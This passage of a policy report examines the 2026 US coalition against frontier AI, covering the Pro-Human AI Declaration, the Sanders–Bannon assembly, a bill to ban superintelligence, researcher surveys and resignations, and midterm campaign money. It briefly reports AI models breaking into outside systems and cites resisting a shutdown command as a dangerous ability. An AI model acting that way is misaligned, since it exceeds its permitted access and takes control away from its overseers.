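| Conservative and religious | Institute for Family Studies, Congress of Christian Leaders | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Walter Kim |
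| Labor | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA | Randi Weingarten |
| Progressive and consumer | Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen, Common Cause | Ralph Nader |
| Technology accountability and AI ethics | Tech Oversight Project, Center for AI and Digital Policy | Meredith Whittaker |
| AI safety | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |

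Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. Whittaker is one of the more surprising signatories on the left. She is president of the Signal Foundation and co-founded the AI Now Institute, where Sarah Myers West has dismissed talk of existential risk. By signing, Whittaker supported a ban on superintelligence as well as the rules on monopolies.

The conservative signers are less surprising, because Bannon and Beck had attacked big technology companies for years and the Institute for Family Studies had campaigned against preemption. All belong to the skeptical camp of the right that The American Conservative described. The names the institute publicized include no business lobby or serving Republican member of Congress, so we can learn little from the declaration about the party's pro-business middle.

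The signers explained the same text in very different ways. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Alan Minsky, who runs Progressive Democrats of America, complained to Nguyen about the "maldistribution of wealth". The campaign group Ekō opens its petition for public signatures, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), with "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" and accuses the industry of making the rich "even more filthy rich". None of that language is in the declaration itself, and Toscano didn't have to endorse it. This is close to what Sunstein recommended, except that the signers publicized their deeper reasons instead of keeping quiet about them.

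The Project Liberty Institute, a signer that wants people to have more control over their data, noted that the provisions on liability and competitive AI ecosystems "will need elaboration". Both provisions concern corporate power, so this reservation fits the prediction that allies hesitate over that subject. It was mild, though, because the organization still signed and asked for more detail rather than for the provisions to be removed.

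The Future of Life Institute's list of participants in New Orleans also includes staff of the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, and of the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute. None of these four organizations was on the list of signers in May. Their absence isn't evidence that they refused, since many organizations avoid joint statements or let staff attend in a personal capacity. Criticism of monopolies is also an unlikely reason for the Roosevelt Institute not signing, because it makes the same criticism.

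The Future of Life Institute first listed the AFL-CIO, the whole union federation, as a signer, then corrected this to the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, a separate body. A reader who saw only the first version would have thought that American labor had made a much bigger commitment.

### The same names on a narrower statement

Five months before the declaration, the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its only demand was a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Like the 2023 extinction statement, it blamed nobody, but it called for something that would cost AI companies a great deal, which the earlier statement had not done.

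Hardin's announcement names Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Bannon, Beck, Rice, the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson, and five Nobel laureates among the first signers of the 2025 statement. The 2026 declaration repeats the statement's central demand almost word for word as one of its 33 principles. Comparing the two documents roughly approximates an experiment that nobody has run on coalition members, in which the same demand appears first on its own and then surrounded by criticism of corporate power.

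Bannon, Beck, Rice, Branson and Bengio signed both, so the added principles on monopolies, bailouts and criminal liability did not deter at least these five. Branson's signature is the most informative because, as the billionaire founder of the Virgin Group, he has more to lose from hostility to big business than a populist broadcaster does.

But the comparison is weak. Organizers publicize the famous people who sign, so anyone who signed in 2025 and declined in 2026 would be missing from the second announcement. Even a complete comparison of names couldn't separate people who disliked the new principles from people who were never asked or didn't reply. The declaration also added 32 principles at once, so a conservative who declined might have objected to the rules on data rights, and one who accepted might have cared only about the principles on children.

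### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On September 15, 2026, the institute held the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event at a hotel near the White House, to press Congress to act faster. Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed a program that also included Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn; the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt; Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot; and Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic over safety fears.

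Both headline speakers attacked the industry's power. Sanders told AI executives to stop funding super PACs that target candidates who want serious rules, and Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". They disagreed about China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, cutting off its access to chips and American technology, before turning to rules at home.

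These remedies conflict less than they seem to in the speeches. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms treaties with it, and a country short of chips may be more willing to agree to a pause. Deciding which remedy comes first is harder, because a treaty requires some trust and a way for countries to inspect each other's computing centers, and a complete quarantine would make both difficult. If domestic rules have to wait until the quarantine is complete, they could be delayed for a very long time.

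Sanders and Bannon agreed about who had too much power, but their disagreement about foreign policy also shows where the alliance is fragile. National-security conservatives who share Bannon's view of China would have more reason to leave over a treaty with Beijing than over the word "oligarchs", which their own side uses.

The event had some effect on the left. Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes* that Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. The organizers also launched a Pro-Human AI Coalition of more than 50 organizations to work on the state legislative sessions that begin in January 2027, and a campaign to "freeze AI" with a national walkout on October 20. Weingarten meanwhile recommended an agreement that teachers' unions had reached with Microsoft to keep student data out of AI training, so a union leader can evidently denounce the industry's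 power and still bargain with one of its largest companies.

### Attacks from the left

The World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026) accused Sanders and the union leaders of giving legitimacy to fascists. The complaint was about both Bannon and Amy Kremer, the organizer of the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. The site also called the Future of Life Institute a lobby funded by the billionaires its speakers denounce, citing $10 million from Musk in 2015 and about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021.

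Musk's funding of the institute is a fair point against any claim that the movement began at the grassroots. But it is a poor guide to what the institute wants now, since a ban on superintelligence would stop Musk's own company from building one. The charge of legitimizing the far right doesn't depend on AI. Someone who thinks Bannon is a danger to democracy could accept every principle in the declaration and still refuse to share a stage with him. This kind of fracture comes from who is in the alliance, so toning down the criticism of corporations would not prevent it. It might make it worse, because hostility to the industry is one of the few things Sanders's supporters have in common with Bannon's.

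Spitfire News made a more practical objection in March, after attending a New York town hall held by Humans First, the group that campaigns against data centers. Almost everyone there raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them. Yet the organizers supported a Florida bill, proposed by Governor Ron DeSantis, that would require a parent's consent before a child could have an account with a chatbot companion. Enforcing it would probably require companies to check the age, and so the identity, of every user. The article argued that left-wing votes help pass such laws but that Republicans like Trump and DeSantis then decide how to apply them.

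A labor or privacy group could reasonably worry about how a child-safety law would be enforced, even if it trusted everyone who drafted it. Suppose a law lets officials penalize companies whose chatbots "manipulate" children. One administration might use it against products that encourage self-harm, and another against products that discuss gender identity. The declaration's principle on child protection is just as open to interpretation. A law with narrow definitions would reduce the problem, but the principle was easy to sign partly because its wording is broad.

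### Attacks from the right, and a split

NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that David Sacks, then one of the White House's leading figures on AI, called Humans First "a censorship power play" while that town hall was still going on. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House have also dismissed the Future of Life Institute's work as doom-mongering that would let China win, according to Dawn.

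Other conservatives attacked the group over its origins. Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes suspicions among Trump's allies that the group was "astroturf", a campaign that hides big donors behind ordinary people. The publisher Jordan Schachtel accused it of presenting somebody else's program as conservative. Kremer replied that Humans First had separated from the center before she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz.

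Leicht had warned that opponents would trace a safety movement to its donors, and they did. They attacked the group for its funding rather than for what it said about corporations, so the same attack would have worked just as well against a group that praised corporations.

Humans First is also the clearest case of a left-right organization that split. In March it had organizers from both sides, including Allen and Jeremy Ornstein, who had been prominent in the climate group Sunrise Movement. A month later it became a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer, who told the Washington Examiner that the joint version was a great idea but "in reality, it just wasn't going to work". She attributed this to left and right using different words and organizing differently.

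Criticism of corporate power can't have been the main reason, because the new version kept it. When she announced the change, Kremer attacked "Big Tech billionaires" for removing Trump from social media and for wanting to develop dangerous AI without restraint. She also kept working with the left, appearing in September at the same Assembly as Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO. The split therefore supports Leicht's advice to keep constituencies in separate organizations, each speaking in its own language. Separate groups can appear at the same event without agreeing on how to talk about Trump, which a single membership group would have to do.

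The conservative version was at least as demanding. On May 18 it released a letter in which more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, asked the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. California's SB 53 does not require this approval.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Eight days after the Assembly, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill that would turn the declaration's most ambitious demand into law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems, such as subverting a shutdown command. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison,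 and companies the "corporate death penalty".

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. By late 2026 the best models already matched skilled people at many kinds of work, so the first definition might apply to products on sale. Reason magazine made that objection in the title of a November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The second definition is closer to what safety researchers fear, but a regulator would need a reliable way to test for that ability without a system actually using it.

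The Sanders-Casar bill contains little economics, even though its sponsors are two of the most prominent critics of corporate power in Congress. Their summary doesn't mention jobs, inequality, data centers or breaking up companies. The criticism of companies appears in the campaign for the bill instead. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) highlighted a warning against letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". The populist sponsors took up the safety movement's central demand and left most of their own program out of the text, so the bill does not look like agenda capture.

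The bill was far from having bipartisan support. Its lead sponsors were Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Casar, a Democrat. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as a proposal from leading progressives. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Several employees of leading AI companies did endorse it, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group.

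Republicans had reasons to stay away from the bill besides Sanders's language about billionaires. It would create a federal department, require approval for new products and threaten engineers with prison, the kinds of remedy that conservatives in the dial tests disliked. Its prominent left-wing sponsors may also have put Republicans off, as Democratic leaders did on climate. In November, Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. If that ban attracts Republican sponsors while the rhetoric stays the same, the breadth of the September bill will look like a better explanation for their absence than the rhetoric.

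The bill also shows that signatures on a declaration do not guarantee votes in Congress. Bannon and Beck had twice signed calls to prohibit superintelligence, so the idea was acceptable to some conservatives with large audiences, but neither man sits in Congress. Blackburn does, and she had attacked the industry as harshly as many Democrats, but speaking at the Assembly did not commit her to any specific policy.

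### What a signature is worth

The number of organizations listed on the declaration is not a useful measure of support. Signing takes a minute, and a signer who agrees only with the declaration's spirit can later oppose any law that follows from it. The list also includes "Self" and "Humanity", although the better-known names belong to real organizations.

Groups also decide for themselves whether to sign, and in this case the institute first chose whom to invite. The published list therefore doesn't show how many allies were lost by criticizing corporate power. Suppose organizers ask 50 conservative groups to sign a declaration with principles against monopolies, and six do. The list would be the same whether 20 of the 50 would have signed without those principles, in which case the declaration lost 14 allies, or only six would have, in which case it may have lost none.

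Bannon, Beck and the Institute for Family Studies signed criticism of corporate power alongside unions and socialists, which disproves the claim that conservatives never will. Neither their signatures nor the institute's own poll of voters can show how many other conservatives would do the same.

Some signers risk more than others. The Trump loyalists who signed the Humans First letter were asking the president for something his administration had resisted, and several could have lost access or influence. A Democratic-leaning union that appears with Bannon risks a quarrel with its own members, but a safety group that signs a text calling for a ban on superintelligence risks almost nothing.

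Weingarten described the declaration to Nguyen as a way to coordinate political opponents, because lawmakers can ignore a teachers' union more easily than one joined by churches and Republicans. She never claimed that the declaration would be enough. "You start with a statement of principles," she said. The state legislative sessions in January will be a harder test. A state bill on executive liability or independent audits will need witnesses, lobbyists and money, and public records will show which of the 50 organizations supplied them.

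## How industry researchers and national-security officials have responded

Company researchers and national-security officials are among the groups that critics of structural arguments most fear losing. The Pro-Human AI Declaration revealed little about either group's views, because its organizers kept the industry away and serving officials rarely sign campaign statements. Researchers have expressed their views in surveys, open letters and resignation notices, but security officials have said much less in public.

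### What AI researchers worry about

In summer 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked AI researchers which one thing about AI worried them most. They sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, including these:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
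| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers. But they counted worries about alignment and control separately, and the two categories together come to at most 7%. Concentration of power and inequality together come to at most 7.7%. Both totals could be lower because one answer could fall into up to three categories. So neither the safety camp's main fear nor the structural critics' main complaint was a leading worry. Some hostility to companies also appeared in other categories. One researcher whose answer was counted as malicious use worried about "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations".

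Asking people for their single biggest worry doesn't reveal their other concerns. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives a very different impression because it reports a 2023 survey in which 1,345 researchers rated each of eleven dangers separately. In that survey, 71% thought worsening inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. Most AI researchers would therefore probably accept a complaint about inequality, even though few would lead with it.

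Neither survey included a question about how researchers feel when someone blames their employer. About 77% of O'Donovan and colleagues' sample worked at universities or research organizations, and only about 4% of the people they invited ended up in the data. Tech Brew (2025), covering an earlier report from the same survey, reported a modest difference between industry and academia. People in the AI industry were a little more willing than the British public to let companies train models on anything publicly available (25% versus 20%), while academics were more likely than the public to insist on the creators' permission.

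Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 524 researchers about trust more directly. The researchers had moderate trust in most Western technology companies to act in the public interest, but little in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what researchers now think of OpenAI or Anthropic. But it suggests that researchers judge companies individually, which makes a sweeping attack on the industry riskier than an attack on one firm. The low trust in militaries also suggests that relations between researchers and security officials were uneasy before anyone tried to bring them into a coalition.

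### What company staff have signed

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. They wrote about biological weapons and cyberattacks and didn't mention profit. The best-known letters against the bill came from companies, trade groups, investors and academics, not from the companies' own researchers.

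These employees supported SB 1047 even though one of its sponsors had complained about concentrated AI markets in a submission to legislators. Many of the employees had probably never read the submission, so their letter is better evidence that staff will oppose their employers over a law than that they will tolerate criticism of corporate power.

A much larger group, 1,171 people working at the leading AI companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The number of signers later passed 1,300. They warned that automated AI research could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing that research.

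This is a mild structural critique, and company leaders signed it too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in a personal comment, describing a "deadly race" that no one involved would stop unilaterally.

As with the 2023 extinction statement, leaders could sign without admitting fault. They could even use this one to excuse continuing, on the grounds that their company can't safely stop alone. The demand also requires little of them for now, since building the tools for a slowdown commits nobody to using them, and the government would have to act first. An engineer who signed it might still refuse to sign a version that included the claim that their employer had too much power.

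### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation on September 8, 2026, after three years working on the first stage of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to reach superintelligence before someone less careful did. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private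 companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

In that last point, Coxon goes beyond complaining about a race and questions who has the right to decide, which is also the AI populists' main concern. If that kind of criticism drove researchers away, his former colleagues should have been among the first to object, because he was describing their workplace.

Two senior colleagues supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marks also claimed that senior employees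 are the most worried.

Hubinger and Marks work on safety, so they may not be typical of the engineers who build and sell products. Neither mentioned oligarchs or capitalism. But they publicly backed a man who had just accused their employer, Anthropic, of recklessness, and they did so as the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

Within a week of resigning, Coxon was on the program of the Pro-Human Assembly alongside Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. Bannon had told Curi beforehand that the "Oligarchs" had lied from the beginning about the dangers of going faster without guardrails. Sharing a program with the two men evidently didn't deter Coxon, but he had already left the industry, so he risked much less than a current employee would have.

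Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition rather than any one company, arguing that it makes every leading company spend too little on safety. Benton, who was moving to the independent evaluation group METR, called for stricter incident reports, minimum standards for safety plans and outside checks. Benton's critique was structural, but these remedies were much the same as those safety groups had already sought in California and New York.

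### Bengio's call and the people who stayed

On October 8, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work to follow Coxon. He argued that safety teams weren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of shipping the next model. He acknowledged that shareholders, profit incentives and rivals constrained chief executives, but didn't accept these constraints as reasons to carry on.

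Bengio tried not to offend the people he wanted to persuade. He said he wasn't judging anyone who stayed, admitted that he had once fooled himself about the danger so he could keep doing work he loved, and granted that insiders have information and resources the public lacks. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. It has no shareholders, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

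There is little public record of how staff who stayed replied to Bengio, so the best evidence of their reasons predates his letter. Benton described safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they leave, but they may take part in enormous harm if they stay. Coxon described an almost resigned mood, in which people keep their heads down and try to make their own work as safe as they can. People who reason this way already accept much of Bengio's account of the race but disagree with him about whether leaving would help.

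Their silence is hard to interpret, because an employee whom Bengio had offended and one whom he had half convinced would both have reasons to say nothing. Employees who do speak may also have to be careful. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025, he wrote about the ethics of working at AI companies in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He notes that he showed the essay to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it, although he was speaking only for himself.

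Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, uses an old distinction from the study of organizations between "exit", which means quitting, and "voice", which means staying and trying to change things. Coxon and Benton chose exit, while Hubinger and Marks chose voice. All four still support action on catastrophic risk, so the resignations were not losses to the coalition.

Resignations can still weaken the coalition by reducing its access and influence inside companies. Suppose 20 of a company's 50 safety researchers take Bengio's advice and join outside groups. All 20 remain in the coalition and will probably speak more freely. But fewer people inside the company can now examine an unreleased model or argue against releasing it, and those who stay may be the least inclined to object.

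### Leaders who agreed and carried on

Company leaders didn't respond to Coxon with anger either. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree", but points out that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the days after the resignation. Bengio says that Amodei and Sam Altman later told the UN Security Council much the same thing he did.

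Their companies' conduct was less accommodating. OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28, shortly before the calls for a slowdown. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training or testing after their models broke into outside systems, but Nolan reports that both were working on more powerful models. Bengio wrote that the chief executives weren't acting as if they believed they had a choice.

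The leaders' reactions count against the prediction that harsh criticism would make companies break off relations with the safety movement. But the criticism arrived soon after the break-ins, which had alarmed the industry's own researchers. A company under such scrutiny may find it wise to agree with its critics, and agreeing commits it to very little if nobody else slows down. Leaders and their staff also have different reasons for accepting a structural explanation. An employee like Marks can use it to understand why the company doesn't do more, while a chief executive can also use it as a defense.

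### When criticism did end cooperation

Industry researchers themselves caused the clearest break between technology companies and the military. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, an AI program for the US Defense Department. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April, and in June Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a large military cloud contract. Belfield judged in 2020 that the campaign had paused relations between the military and American technology companies, and might have complicated them permanently.

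This is a precedent for a split between industry researchers and national-security officials. But the employees objected to military work, not to profit or monopoly, and the military lost a contractor because researchers disliked what it wanted to do. A coalition that avoided criticizing corporations would be just as vulnerable to that kind of split, and might be more vulnerable if it replaced talk of corporate power with talk of military strength to please security officials.

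A second case shows that people can win concessions by threatening to withdraw cooperation. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean research institute, because they feared it was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

There is no equally clear example of company researchers who stopped working on safety, or of a company that shut out safety groups, because campaigners had attacked corporate power. The evidence is thin because these reactions are rarely recorded. A manager who stops returning a campaigner's calls doesn't usually announce it, and a sympathetic engineer who lost interest in AI safety after reading about "oligarchs" would leave no record. Public letters and resignations also come disproportionately from people who are willing to criticize their employers.

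Belfield attributes the staff campaigns' successes partly to the bargaining power of AI specialists, who were scarce and hard to replace. That power may not last. *Pacing the Frontier* says leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and a company that can replace researchers with software has less reason to fear their resignations. The coalition would then gain less influence over companies by keeping their staff friendly.

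### Why security officials want strong American companies

The US government wants AI for intelligence, cyber defense and weapons, and the most capable systems come from a few private companies. Officials who expect a long contest with China therefore have reason to want those companies to succeed, even if they dislike the people who run them.

The companies' importance to the economy strengthens that interest. One expert on Saeri and colleagues' panel estimated that ten companies, most of them now AI companies, made up 38% of the S&P 500 stock index. A structural critic would use that figure to show that a few firms have too much power, while an official might conclude that the country must not let those firms fail.

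Some executives encourage officials to see things that way. Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells software to the military and intelligence agencies. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* quotes his argument that without a link to the military, the industry would have an "enormous problem" explaining to Americans why they should accept such severe disruption. If the public believed the disruption mainly served shareholders, that justification would be much less convincing. An official who relied on it would have a reason to resist a critique of profit in particular.

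Officials, however, are mostly interested in what a law would do, which doesn't depend on whether its sponsors criticized capitalism. Suppose the best American models are six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. An incident-reporting rule would leave that lead almost unchanged, but a one-year halt that bound only American companies could turn it into a six-month deficit. Officials could reasonably disagree about breaking up a leading company, which might slow it down or create new competitors.

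### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

In a report published on November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese models with freely downloadable weights because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

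The chairs recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. They were willing to criticize well-known American companies for putting price ahead of national security, and to restrict what some of them could use, which shows that conservatives focused on security don't automatically defend what businesses want.

The remedy is hard to reconcile with the aims of both wings of the coalition. Anti-monopoly campaigners might welcome more open American models as an alternative to a few dominant companies, but many safety researchers would worry because developers can't recall an open model. A costly safety rule that applied only to American developers might also push businesses toward the Chinese models the chairs want to keep out. That gives security-minded lawmakers a practical reason to resist strict rules, whatever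 language supporters use.

The report is still weak evidence about whether the coalition would fracture. The chairs were writing about Chinese technology, not responding to critics of American AI companies. They are also elected politicians, so their views don't show what intelligence and defense officials think.

### The administration's change of tone

President Trump's statements moved in the opposite direction from what the fracture argument would suggest. On September 14, the day before Sanders and Bannon spoke at the Assembly, the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that Trump had dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reported that he set up an AI task force on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

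By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. But Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that in the same remarks he opposed "any form of robust regulation".

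Trump took AI risk more seriously, at least in public, while Bannon, Sanders and others were denouncing the industry's power. That is evidence against the idea that such language would make the administration dismiss the danger, but it doesn't show that the language helped. The break-ins by AI models and a rise in cyberattacks are more likely reasons for a president to involve the intelligence agencies, and an approaching election may also have mattered. Trump still opposed strong regulation after his tone changed.

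David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, had earlier complained that AI chief executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". He was talking about warnings from people like Amodei and Altman, who were not attacking their own industry's wealth. Neutral language about severe risks can thus annoy officials even when it comes from companies they want to protect.

### Former officials and serving ones

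Former security officials have signed statements backing measures that would cost the companies a great deal. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. That statement didn't blame anyone, so his signature is weak evidence of whether he would accept structural critique. Susan Rice is a more useful example because she signed both that statement and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which does criticize corporate power.

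Rice no longer has to work with AI companies as a government official, defend an administration's policy or win a budget from Congress. She also served Democratic presidents, whose party is generally more comfortable with antitrust enforcement. Her signature shows that someone with a serious security background would accept such language, but it doesn't show how a Pentagon official serving under Trump would react.

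Serving officials have left almost no direct evidence of how they have responded. Sacks and Trump speak as politicians, and we can't tell from Clayton's appointment to the task force what he thinks of corporate power. Career officials usually can't publicly endorse a campaign, so we can't infer their opinions from missing signatures. A better test would be whether agencies kept sharing information with safety groups and inviting them to meetings after those groups had appeared alongside Sanders or Bannon, but little of that is public.

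### The critique or the demand to slow down

The best evidence comparing researchers' views on corporate power and on pausing research is a survey by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers. Respondents were more willing to accept a drastic limit on corporate power than a delay to research. According to The Decoder, 82% thought that if private companies developed artificial general intelligence, it should be under public control, yet 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. If the same people answered both questions, at least 52% held both views.

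However, van der Weij notes that only 19% of the 475 respondents worked for companies, while 67% were academics. In principle, nearly all the corporate respondents could have been among the 18% who didn't support public control. Academics have little to lose if the government takes charge of a company's system, but a pause might stop their own work.

Opinion about slowing down has probably also changed since then. When O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2024, four in ten said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should. Two years later, more than 1,000 company employees asked for the means to slow down together. They didn't ask for an immediate pause, and they may not represent their colleagues, but we can no longer assume that company staff reject any talk of a slowdown.

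Company leaders and the administration object mostly to the remedy. Amodei accepted much of Coxon's criticism but kept building AI. Trump accepted "guardrails" but rejected robust regulation. Several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to "ban AI" before the 2028 election. A ban would hurt them whether its supporters argued about extinction or billionaires.

One of the remedies that follow from structural critique could divide people who agree about the race. Benton points out that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk breaking antitrust law, and wants them to have legal cover. Anti-monopoly campaigners have reason to be suspicious, since antitrust law exists to prevent the largest companies from agreeing to limit output. If Congress takes up such an exemption, researchers who want a coordinated slowdown and campaigners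 who want to break up the companies would end up on opposite sides, even if they had signed the same attack on corporate power.

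## Campaign money and votes in the 2026 US midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Two wings of the AI risk coalition spent money on the elections differently. The Public First network, which belongs to the AI Safety faction, supported candidates in both parties who were open to regulating AI. The two populist committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates who had accepted the industry's money or supported its positions. All the candidates the populists attacked lost, as did most of the Republicans Public First supported, which looks like a victory for open hostility to the industry.

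### Who paid for the campaigns

The AI industry's main campaign funding network was Leading the Future, which supports light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traces $125 million of its money to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; his wife, Anna; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and the firm's founders. Leading the Future gave $20 million each to Think Big, a super PAC aimed at Democratic voters, and American Mission, which is aimed at Republicans.

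Public First also has an arm for each party. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It sent $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC.

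Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million in two payments, but Anthropic (2026) says that neither can go toward influencing an election. The $24.3 million that reached the super PACs must have come from other donors, whom the nonprofit doesn't have to name. Anthropic's money could still help indirectly, by paying for public education and leaving more of the other donations for campaigns. Tax rules limit this by barring such a nonprofit from making campaigning for candidates its primary activity. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that people usually take the rule to mean that campaigning must make up less than half of the nonprofit's spending. Anthropic's staff also gave directly. Dario Amodei donated $1 million, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that executives and employees supplied much of the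 $3.4 million that Public First PAC raised in the second quarter.

Guardrails Alliance started in June with $5 million from tech employees, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Gage lists AI-industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors among Guardrails Alliance's funders. The alliance had raised $11.7 million by mid-October. Tomorrow Together, which relies on Democratic donors, began only in September. Its founders are Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy.

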